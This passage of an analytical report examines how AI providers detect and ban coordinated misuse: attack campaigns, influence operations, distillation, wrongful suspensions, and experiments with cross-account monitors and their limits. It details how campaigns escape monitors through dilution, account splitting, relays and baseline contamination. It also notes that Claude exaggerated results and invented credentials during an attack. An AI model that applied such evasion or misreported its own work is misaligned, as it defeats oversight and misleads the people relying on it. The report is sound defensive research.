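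Better detection could in principle explain the whole change. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers behave the same way all year. At first Anthropic catches 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, which makes 200 and 100 accounts, so a third of the sample is higher-risk. Its detection then improves, and it catches 25% of the higher-risk group but still 20% of the low-risk group. The sample now has 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share is 56%.

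The explanation is probably a mixture. Techniques that attackers use once they are inside a network became more common in the second half, which fits the paper's interpretation. But this evidence comes from the same accounts that were caught.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts may have affected other results too. About 80% of them misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Attackers may well prefer it, but an agent also leaves a long record of the commands it ran, so its users are more likely to meet the requirement for detail than someone who asked a few questions in a chat. The 69% who used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, may also be overrepresented, because a request for malware is easier to recognise than a task split into harmless-looking pieces.

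The study also treats each account as one actor, so a person with ten accounts would count as ten attackers. This is a problem for measuring coordinated misuse. The Iranian malware developer who spread free accounts over 16 organisations could alone have made up a noticeable part of the sample.

The sample is more useful for comparing caught accounts with each other. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so a detector that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it alongside them. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect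 this.

The sample contains only banned accounts, so it can't show how many innocent people the new detectors would flag. Those people could include security consultants, who also automate attacks on their clients' systems. Anthropic runs a verification programme so that such people can keep using its models for higher-risk work. The programme protects them from some mistakes but requires them to identify themselves.

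### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now its principal investigator, published in 2020. "Breakout" means that a message spreads beyond the accounts that were set up to push it. The scale has six categories:

1. The operation stays on one platform and doesn't break out.
2. It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out.
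3. It breaks out on several platforms.
4. It spreads beyond social media, for instance into news outlets.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), published in June, put the Chinese operation it describes in Category One. Most of the operation's posts got little or no visible engagement. In October, OpenAI put the Russian operation Dark Clark in Category Five, a first for the company according to Bot Mutiny. It probably did so because the operation's false story about Peruvian schools had reached the press in Peru and Poland, and some articles included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

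OpenAI gave the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines a Four for its articles and a Two for its social media comments. It had earlier given a Four to a Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) nevertheless describes the October ratings as the first time OpenAI had reported high-impact campaigns.

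The rating describes what an operation achieved while it was running, so a low rating can be credited to a ban only if the operation would otherwise have found a larger audience. The Tech and Tariffs posts were already failing when OpenAI acted, so the operation would probably have been rated One even if OpenAI had never noticed it.

The Five also doesn't prove that OpenAI's ban failed. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI mostly didn't see them use its models to make campaign material, though Antoniuk notes some exceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The operation's local researchers did much of its work without AI. A ban could take away a useful office tool, but it couldn't remove those researchers or the false stories already in circulation.

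OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and that those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Comparing prompts works less well against the operations that use real outlets. An order for fifty short comments in the voice of an American voter is easy to recognise, especially when several accounts place it, but a request to polish a long article on foreign policy looks like ordinary editing. Providers may therefore find it easiest to catch the operations with the least reach.

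OpenAI also does the rating itself. One of the June campaigns criticised American data centres, and CyberScoop points out that OpenAI isn't neutral on that subject because it has tried to raise money to build them. The low ratings count somewhat in OpenAI's favour, since blaming foreign propaganda for the public's opposition would have been convenient.

### After the ban

What the operators do next is a better test of a ban. After OpenAI banned the accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations found that the institute's website was still online and publishing new material. The ban cut off the operators' access to ChatGPT but did not stop the operation, which OpenAI had placed at the low end of Category Three.

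The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. In March 2026, Meta stopped a campaign that used one of the same invented names. If the same people ran both, they continued for about seven months after Meta acted.

Some abusers return to the same provider, as Alibaba did when it moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Others use several providers from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI said threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, and gave a Chinese influence operator as an example. Such an operator doesn't need to replace a banned account if another company's model can do the same job. Zhipu's switch to models with weaker safeguards, described earlier, is more direct evidence that safeguards push misuse to other models, because Zhipu's staff gave the safeguards as their reason for switching.

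Sharing information between providers makes it harder for abusers to move from one to another. Anthropic found the Kenyan propaganda account after a warning from OpenAI. But an abuser can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Their activity then no longer appears in any provider's logs, so providers can't tell whether they switched or gave up.

Bans can be worthwhile even when abusers come back, because new accounts cost money and take time to set up, and a network may be smaller when it returns. If bans cut the kettle network from a thousand fake reviews a day to two hundred, they would prevent most of the harm even if the network survived. To measure this, a provider would have to follow banned networks for months and record how many returned, how quickly, and at what size. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million doesn't include this information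 because it counts accounts rather than the people behind them.

### Wrongful suspensions

The best-documented mass wrongful suspension happened at OpenAI on June 5, 2026. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice, records that OpenAI restored access for "incorrectly suspended users" and emailed them. The incident lasted two hours and 42 minutes. The notice doesn't include the number of people who lost access or the cause of the mistake.

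In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) described appealing a ban immediately and getting what looked like an automatic rejection. According to the post, OpenAI later restored the accounts of everyone who hadn't appealed, but support staff said they couldn't reopen a final decision, even one made before the general fix.

OpenAI's representative on the forum disagreed about the facts, writing that the company had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. OpenAI may be right about the date, since June 5 was a Friday and Madbaron remembered the ban as "probably" on a Thursday. But the representative confirmed that support staff can't reverse a final decision or start a second review. If a faulty detector suspends thousands of people, those who appeal fastest could therefore get a final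 rejection before anyone at the company knows about the error.

In another case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to work out how it functions. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that the company restored the account after 11 days, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

The evidence about a wave of closures in November 2026 is much weaker. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports complaints on Reddit and in Chinese developer forums, some from people who paid $200 a month and said they got no warning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified and adds that some users lost access to their saved chats.

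According to 机器之心, the closures seemed to fall mainly on resold or shared accounts, accounts from countries with low prices, and accounts with a student discount. Some people said they had only used the free version to read academic papers. People who broke the rules also have a reason to say this, so we can't tell from the complaints how many closures were wrong. But in several of these groups, honest and dishonest users look alike. A real student resembles a fraudster with a fake student card, and colleagues who share a team plan resemble a small reseller's customers.

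A mistaken ban on a whole organisation would do more damage, because one employee's behaviour, or a thief's use of a stolen key, could stop everyone's work. A developer's blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, says that companies have lost access to Claude in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens or whether the bans were wrong.

### How users can appeal

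OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* tells users to appeal by email or through the company's support page. It says OpenAI "may" tell them the details of a decision and the reasons for it, and will reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action, which might put off some honest users.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to a form that they can open only by logging in to the banned account. Users of Anthropic's individual plans who were banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data. This is a good rule because it limits the harm of a wrongful ban before any appeal is decided.

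Bans for coordination are especially hard to appeal. Someone accused of writing a forbidden prompt can explain what it was for, but a user whose account was linked to a fraud ring through a flatmate's phone number may not know the link exists. The provider can't fully explain the link without revealing information about the flatmate, and it may not want to show real abusers how it detects them. It could still name the type of evidence it used, such as a shared payment card or phone number, so that the user can respond to it.

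### What outsiders can check

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign of November 2025 because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other defenders search for the same attackers. Some critics also doubted that Claude had done as much of the hacking as Anthropic said, and suspected the company of advertising its own model. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results and invented credentials.

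Guru and colleagues later reported that the attackers connected Claude Code to open-source security testing tools, and that Claude explored networks, found credentials and chose its next steps, while a human directed the final theft of data. These further details make the division of labour clearer, but they don't settle the dispute, because they also come from Anthropic and still don't include traces that an outsider could look for.

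Anthropic has responded to the general complaint by saying that it regularly shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. Those partners may be able to check its claims, but the public can't. Publishing the indicators in this case might also have helped less than the critics hoped, because many honest security testers use the same open-source tools. Traces of the tools alone would have pointed to many innocent people.

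Influence operations are easier to check because their posts and articles are public, but outsiders can confirm only that the material exists and looks deceptive. They have to trust OpenAI's claims that the text came from ChatGPT and that the accounts that requested it belonged to the same operation.

Critics can also fairly object that providers publish their successes and leave out investigations that found no misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its investigators must have decided that some of these users were innocent. Publishing a few such cases, without personal details, would help outsiders judge how much evidence a provider requires before it bans a group of accounts.

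## Experiments with monitors that compare accounts

Providers' case reports and ban totals leave out the networks that nobody found. Researchers can avoid this gap by planting a network of hostile accounts in a stream of ordinary requests and counting how often a monitor finds it. Because they know which accounts are hostile, they can measure both the catch rate and the false positive rate. But they don't have a provider's logs, so they use public or simulated traffic, which affects the results considerably.

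### From one user's history to many accounts

Some tests compare only a single user's requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assembled hard questions about biology and cybersecurity and tested whether a monitor could recognise users who had split them into harmless-looking parts. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a language model judged them together. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful user above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this method raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With Llama-Guard, a smaller judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both did worse when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history.

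*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running checklist of the parts of a harmful project that each user has obtained. In 336 test scenarios, it caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately.

Giving a model more history doesn't always help. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a model that read the full message log and one that judged single sessions both failed against attacks rewritten to avoid detection. Only a model that read a short selection of the most surprising messages maintained its catch rate.

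The systems that keep a history for each user rely on an abuser sticking to one account, so they have the same weakness as Anthropic's summaries of single accounts.

### A monitor with a shared memory

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped this assumption. Their stateful monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that sees only the current conversation, scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1.
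2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centres of its existing clusters, which hold conversations from all accounts. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster and adjusts the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and sorted by score.
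5. The system calls a second model if the new request looks fairly suspicious on its own, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions. The second model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations and allows or refuses it.

The system calls the second model when the sum of a cluster's highest scores reaches a threshold. Suppose it refuses any request scoring 0.9 or higher and calls the second model when a cluster's top four scores total at least 2. If four accounts in a cluster each sent a request scoring 0.55, all four requests would get past an ordinary monitor, but their scores would total 2.2, so the system would call the second model.

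Grouping earlier conversations into running clusters keeps the system fast enough for live traffic. If 100,000 earlier conversations form 500 clusters, a new conversation needs 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. The system added almost no delay compared with an ordinary monitor for about 99% of requests, while the rest had to wait for the second model.

The second model is instructed to treat similar signs in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or bug bounties. The instructions include a warning that the policy can still block legitimate security work.

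Like other monitors that rely on harm scores, this one would miss the kettle-review network, because the cluster's total would never reach the threshold.

### Results with ten and a hundred times as much ordinary traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues used 50 hacking exercises that AI agents had split among separate accounts. They hid the resulting conversations among public transcripts of coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with new background traffic. The stateful monitor and the ordinary one used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if it contained any refusal.

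With ten times as much harmless as hostile traffic, the stateful monitor caught 81.1–87.2% of campaigns at false positive rates of 2.35–3.09%, depending on its settings. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at a false positive rate of 2.72%. The table shows the results with a hundred times as much harmless traffic, and what the same false positive rates would mean for a provider with ten million harmless conversations a day.

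| Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate | Harmless conversations with a refusal, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 147,000 |
| Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% | 147,000 |
| Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% | 430,000 |
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% | 901,000 |

At 1.47%, the stateful monitor, which compares accounts, caught about five more campaigns out of 50 than the ordinary monitor but didn't reduce the number of innocent people affected. Its advantage is clearer at the higher catch rate, where the ordinary monitor interrupts twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one. The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters when the last steps do the most damage.

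More background traffic made campaigns harder to detect. To catch roughly 85% of them, the stateful monitor needed a false positive rate of about 3% at the lower traffic volume and 4.30% at the higher one. Even at the higher volume, about one conversation in a hundred was hostile, which is probably a far higher share than a large provider sees.

A refusal is less serious than a ban, and many people would just rephrase the request. But if the provider wanted staff to spend ten minutes checking each of the 147,000 daily cases, it would need about 3,000 people working eight hours a day. Reducing the cases to 1,000 a day would require a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 150 times lower than the lowest rate in the table.

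These totals may be too high for a general chatbot. The harmless traffic in the test came largely from programming, which is easier to mistake for hacking than a conversation about recipes is. A provider could also run the monitor only on requests related to cybersecurity. The mistakes would then mainly affect programmers and security testers.

The size of the improvement also depends on the ordinary monitor used for comparison. In an earlier test in the same paper, the ordinary monitor caught about 20% of distributed attacks at "modest" false positive rates, compared with 55–75% in the main results. Newer monitors may do much better. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared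 with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. A stateful system could use such a classifier for its first step, but nobody seems to have tested how much comparing accounts would then add.

Timing remains a problem even within one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their preferred type separated split attacks from harmless work well, with an AUC of 0.95. But all the monitors were poor at timing their first flag, which should come after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent carries out the overall goal.

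### Attackers who repeat themselves

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The testers could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

An earlier version of the monitor had two weaknesses. Related evidence could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second model's review, and ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long, which caused false positives. The final version therefore examines several related clusters at once and gives the second model only the most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.

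In the exercise, the monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model past its safety training. The testers rarely succeeded at the first attempt and reused variants of the same attack in new sessions and under new user IDs. The monitor could compare these variants, so it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A longer history within one conversation helped only at first. The monitor also caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second model.

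This is encouraging, because switching accounts doesn't erase the record of failed attempts. But six people working on a fixed set of exercises for two months probably repeat themselves more than unrelated criminals would. Honest users, such as a security consultant who rewords a refused request several times, also leave a similar record, and the published results don't include how often the monitor flagged them.

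### Linking requests without any accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. The system stores embeddings of all earlier requests. If a new request nearly repeats an old one, the system repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise it uses a second embedding model, trained to place parts of the same harmful project close together even when their topics differ. If this model places the new request close enough to any stored one, the system blocks it.

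TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful projects in data drawn from a collection of 3.62 million requests, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Attackers who knew the system's design and had a copy of its model succeeded at most 18% of the time.

The 0.2% is measured per request and the stateful monitor's 1.47% per conversation, so the lower figure doesn't show that the system makes fewer mistakes. If mistakes were independent, about 2% of harmless ten-request conversations would contain at least one block. Sun and colleagues also removed duplicates from their data, whereas real users send the same harmless requests over and over. The check for repeats should help, but the test couldn't measure how well. If the system wrongly blocks a common question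 once, it could keep blocking everyone who asks it.

Memory is another limit. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory held about six million requests, less than a day's traffic for the provider in the earlier example. The system can save space by merging similar old requests, and it lost little accuracy when its memory held only a quarter of the traffic.

### Searching for accounts that move together

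TwinGate and the stateful monitor look for harmful projects. Khilar studied distillation, in which each request may be harmless and the provider has to recognise that a group of accounts is collecting training data. The monitor in this study uses only the text of requests, not payment details or network addresses, and examines a week of requests at a time.

The monitor first builds a profile of each account's week from the embeddings of its requests. An account that keeps returning to one topic gets a more pronounced profile. The monitor then compares the profile with all traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a topic everybody is asking about doesn't count as unusual. The difference shows how far, and in which direction, the account departs from normal.

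The next step is to find accounts that differ from normal in the same direction. Suppose there are only two topics, and account A differs from normal by (4, 0), B by (1, 0) and C by (0, 5). A and B differ in the same direction, as two members of a campaign might. C could be a person with an unusual hobby. To compare two accounts, the monitor multiplies their figures for each topic and adds the results. The total is 4 for A and B, and 0 for C with either of them. But C compared with itself gives 25, so a method that includes self-comparisons picks out C.

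Khilar's most robust version, called hollowed selection, removes the self-comparisons and divides by the size of each departure. A and B then match perfectly:

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 0 \times 0}{4 \times 1} = 1$$

C matches nobody. This also helps against campaigns diluted with ordinary requests, since dilution makes an account's departure smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Finally, the monitor scores the group it has found. The score is high if the group concentrates on a broad topic without sending many near-copies of the same request. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

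Khilar set this threshold using whole past weeks after simpler methods failed. A threshold set once on early weeks gave false alarms on 12% of later innocent samples instead of the intended 1%. Changes in ordinary traffic also caused false alarms for the detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which compares all the requests in a period with past traffic, without looking for a group of accounts. In Khilar's first set of tests, its false alarm rate was 11.6%, against an intended 1%.

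### A frozen test on 17 unseen weeks

The data came from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations that identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses. Khilar treated these addresses as accounts and inserted 50 hostile accounts into each week's traffic. The hostile accounts sent about 1,640 requests in total, so each was about as active as an ordinary user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of these campaigns.

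Khilar had repeatedly adjusted the design while looking at results from the same 24 weeks, which tends to make a method look better than it is. For the final test, Khilar therefore fixed every setting in advance and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often three versions raised an alarm. The basic version includes the self-comparisons. The multi-group version applies hollowed selection to several candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

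| Traffic | Basic | Hollowed selection | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, diluted | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Innocent evaluation, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent evaluation, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The plain dataset campaign was easy to find. Hollowed selection was the only one of the three versions that still caught diluted campaigns, and it caught 96% of them when it examined each week's whole population instead of a smaller sample. The multi-group version caught 36–42% of diluted campaigns during development but none in the frozen test.

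The false alarm rates are low, but they are uncertain because they are based on only 17 weeks. They also measure something different from the stateful monitor's false positive rate. A rate of 1.9% means that about one in fifty samples of innocent traffic set off an alarm, not that the monitor flagged one in fifty innocent accounts.

When the basic version raised a correct alarm during development, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were hostile, but it flagged only 12–31% of the hostile accounts. The flagged accounts would give a reviewer a good place to start, but banning only those would leave most of the network running.

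All versions did much worse when the campaign had gradually contaminated the past weeks of traffic used as the baseline for normal activity. Hollowed selection then caught 32% of undiluted campaigns instead of 98%, and the multi-group version caught none. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed copy of older traffic for comparison and checking whether thresholds have drifted.

Khilar also measured what an abuser would gain from campaigns that escape detection, by training a small model on the answers each campaign collected. With 3,000 requests, the plain dataset campaign raised the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that no version of the monitor detected raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. Avoiding detection therefore greatly reduced the gain in this test, but it made no measurable difference when the trained model already had most of the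 skill. The experiment did not include relays, which have a ready supply of natural-looking prompts.

Even quick detection may come too late to prevent much of the gain. The monitor usually detected the plain campaign in its first week, but by then the campaign had collected enough answers to raise the score by 8.8 points.

### Why innocent evaluation scripts set it off

The bottom two rows of the frozen-test table are the most worrying for a provider. Companies and universities that test a model may split the work across several accounts to finish sooner. In Khilar's simulation, innocent teams did this with a public set of maths problems, and those with ten accounts set off each version of the monitor about as often as a distillation campaign did.

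This happens because the monitor detects that a group's topics differ from everyone else's, but not why. Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-written training data, but during development it caught campaigns with human-written questions more often (94%) than those with generated ones (79%). Evaluations on a wide range of subjects caused far fewer alarms, in 2–7% of weeks, because they don't concentrate on one topic.

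The 2% false alarm rate is therefore misleading for a company with many business customers. If at least one customer ran a maths evaluation from ten accounts every week, the monitor would raise an alarm nearly every week. Automatic bans would then regularly hit researchers and potential customers who are comparing models.

Account information could clear many of these people of suspicion. Ten keys that belong to one university, with one bill and a named contact, are easy to explain. A small research group whose members each pay with their own card looks more like a hidden network, so the provider would have to ask what they are doing.

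Khilar also simulated a more active check, in which the provider slows a suspicious group at random times and watches whether its work moves to other accounts. This exposed every campaign that moved its work. But innocent teams that shared a task queue also moved their work when some of their accounts slowed, and they failed the check in 82–98% of runs. The check took twelve weeks and slowed honest customers during that time.

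### A few abusers among many accounts

In the main tests, hostile accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a sample. A large provider would have a much smaller share, so Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and added more innocent ones, drawn from different weeks of the year. The basic version's catch rate fell steadily:

| Accounts in total | Hostile share | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
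| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Khilar set the thresholds using the innocent samples from the test, which a provider couldn't do. With realistic thresholds, Khilar found no version with both a low false alarm rate and a good catch rate when hostile accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would be more than 2.5% of the total only at a provider with fewer than a million accounts.

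The evidence was still present as the population grew. When Khilar gave the monitor the correct list of 50 accounts, the group scored above the threshold at every population size. The monitor failed because larger populations contain more innocent people with similar interests, which led it to pick other groups first.

The multi-group version was designed to solve this problem. It found 93–100% of undiluted campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts, but again only with thresholds that a provider couldn't set. With realistic thresholds, its false alarm rate was at least 5%.

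Khilar estimates that this version would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000, or 0.16%. If the population also contained one network of 50 accounts and the monitor found all of them, about three quarters of the flagged accounts would still be innocent.

These results apply to abusers who keep each account's volume normal, which the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba did not.

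### Starting from accounts already under suspicion

The method works much better when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Khilar gave it 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts (30%), as if shared payment details had revealed them, and had it look for other accounts whose requests leaned the same way. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign.

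This is a much easier task, because the monitor no longer has to distinguish the campaign from every innocent group with a common interest. It is useful to a provider that has found some of a proxy network's accounts through a payment card and wants to find the accounts that use other cards. The provider can also start with a group of accounts that ask similar questions and then check whether they share a device or billing details.

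However, the result depends on two favourable conditions. The size of the campaign was known in advance, so Khilar's method could stop at roughly the right point. A provider that expects 50 accounts when there are only 20 would add innocent ones to fill the list. The method also started from accounts that were certain to be hostile. If a provider starts with 15 pupils who share a school network and mistakes them for a fraud ring, the same method will flag their classmates too.

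### How the test traffic differs from real traffic

None of these experiments used a provider's own API logs, and their error rates don't count the same thing.

| Monitor | Ordinary traffic in the test | Hostile share | What counts as a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Public transcripts of coding agents and web assistants | About 9% or 1% of conversations | A harmless conversation with a refusal |
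| Sun and colleagues | Public collections of instructions, without duplicates | About 1% of tasks | A blocked harmless request |
| Khilar | Public chatbot log | 14–50% of accounts in the main tests | An alarm on a sample with no campaign |

WildChat is the most realistic of the three sources because real people wrote the requests during the same weeks. But they were using a chatbot, whereas much API traffic comes from software, and a company may send the same template a million times. Innocent API accounts therefore probably resemble each other more than WildChat's users do, which would make a campaign harder to detect.

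Treating an IP address as an account adds further errors. A university may appear as one busy user, while a person who uses a VPN may appear as several users with the same interests. In most tests, Khilar also left out addresses with fewer than ten requests a week, so the results provide little evidence about networks that send only a few requests from each address.

Ordinary traffic also changes over time. Khilar calculated the ratio of the strongest common pattern among innocent accounts to the pattern that remained after shuffling requests between them. A ratio of 1 would mean that the accounts had no more in common than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the frozen test, although both periods came from the same chatbot log. Khilar has published a script that lets a provider calculate the ratio from its own logs without examples of abuse.

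## Mathematical limits on finding groups from their queries

Innocent evaluation scripts set off Khilar's monitor about as often as distillation campaigns did. Better software might prevent some of these false alarms, but not all. If some innocent groups send the same kinds of requests as a campaign, a monitor that sees only requests can't reliably catch the campaign without also flagging those groups.

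### The benign-coordination barrier

Suppose a monitor scores every group of accounts for how distinctive its requests are, and raises an alarm when the highest score in a week exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the provider looks at weeks without a campaign and decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm. Khilar calls the result the benign-coordination barrier:

$$B_\alpha(A) = \min\{\tau : P(M_A \le \tau) \ge 1 - \alpha\}$$

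Here *A* is the number of accounts, *M* is the score of the most distinctive innocent group in a week, and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. The barrier is the lowest threshold τ that *M* does not exceed in at least a fraction 1 − α of weeks. The monitor detects a campaign only if the campaign's score is above this barrier.

For example, a provider might record the highest score of any innocent group in each of 100 weeks. The top score is 4.1, from a week of university exams, and the next highest is 3.2. With α = 1%, the barrier is 3.2, because only one week in 100 exceeded it. A campaign that scores 3 goes unnoticed, even if no innocent group scored above 2 that week.

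Khilar concedes that for this kind of monitor the definition does little more than restate what a threshold is. The definition is still useful in practice because the barrier depends only on innocent traffic, so a provider can measure it without examples of abuse.

A single group of innocent accounts can make campaigns much harder to detect. In a simulation with an image classifier, Khilar's detectors caught every campaign among 100 accounts when innocent users acted independently, but none when each period contained one tight cluster of innocent accounts. On a scale where unrelated requests score 1, the campaigns scored 26–30 and the innocent clusters scored 83–159.

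Researchers who study social networks have encountered the same problem. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) finds that analysts can nearly always extract a group of accounts whose activity overlaps significantly, but that the density of the overlap is little help in telling whether the group is an information operation. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), existing methods detect coordination well but have had limited success separating harmless cases from harmful ones.

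In theory, the barrier rises with the number of innocent groups. If ten appear each week and their scores are independent, a campaign has to outscore about 99.9% of innocent groups at α = 1%. With 100 groups a week, it has to outscore about 99.99%. In Khilar's data, however, the basic monitor's threshold stayed between 2.95 and 4.35, with no upward trend, as the population grew from 250 accounts to 10,000. But these populations combined accounts from different weeks, which removed much of the coordination that arises when people react to the same deadline or news story. We still don't know whether the barrier is higher for a large provider.

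### When innocent groups match a campaign exactly

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* requires that a defence based on monitoring queries both catch clients who try to copy the model and let honest clients use it freely. These requirements conflict when honest clients behave like the copiers.

Let π be the probability that a week contains an innocent group whose requests are statistically identical to the campaign's. The monitor may raise an alarm in at most a share α of innocent weeks, and those alarms include the ones that matching groups set off:

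$$\alpha \ge P(\text{alarm}) \ge \pi \times P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{matching group})$$

Dividing by π gives

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{matching group}) \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

The monitor cannot distinguish a week with a campaign from a week with a matching group, so its probability of detecting the campaign is also at most α/π.

With α = 1% and π = 20%, the limit is 0.01/0.2, or 5%. Out of 1,000 innocent weeks, 200 contain a matching group, and the monitor may raise only ten false alarms. Even if all ten occur in those 200 weeks, it raises an alarm in only 5% of them. For other values of π, the table gives the limit and the false-alarm rate a provider would have to accept to catch 80% of campaigns.

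| Weeks with a matching innocent group (π) | Highest possible detection rate at α = 1% | Lowest α that allows 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 50% | 2% | 40% |
| 100% | 1% | 80% |

The bound applies to every possible test of the queries, however large the model used to run it. Khilar takes the argument from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. In steganography, a hidden message is safe from detection if it looks exactly like ordinary traffic.

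A false alarm doesn't necessarily lead to a wrongful ban, though. With π = 20%, a provider that wants to catch 80% of campaigns would have to investigate at least eight false alarms a year. Staff can manage that many if they can quickly find out who the people are, but they can't learn that from the queries alone.

A large provider probably sees several matching groups every week. If the weekly count normally varies between 90 and 110, one extra group would hardly be noticeable, and the count wouldn't identify which group was the campaign.

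### Relays

A relay forwards real users' requests, so innocent groups that match it may be very common. If the relaying accounts behave exactly like ordinary accounts, π is close to 1, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate detects the relay in about 1% of weeks, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

This conclusion assumes that relayed requests resemble ordinary ones, both individually and in how they occur together within an account. Khilar didn't test this assumption, and calls a simulation of relays the most important remaining experiment.

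The assumption could fail if a relay mixes many people's conversations in one account, so that a Brazilian law student's question comes between two from a Polish programmer. It could also fail if the relay forwards only certain requests. DeepSeek's relay, which Anthropic says selected users of particular coding tools, probably carried an unusually high share of programming requests.

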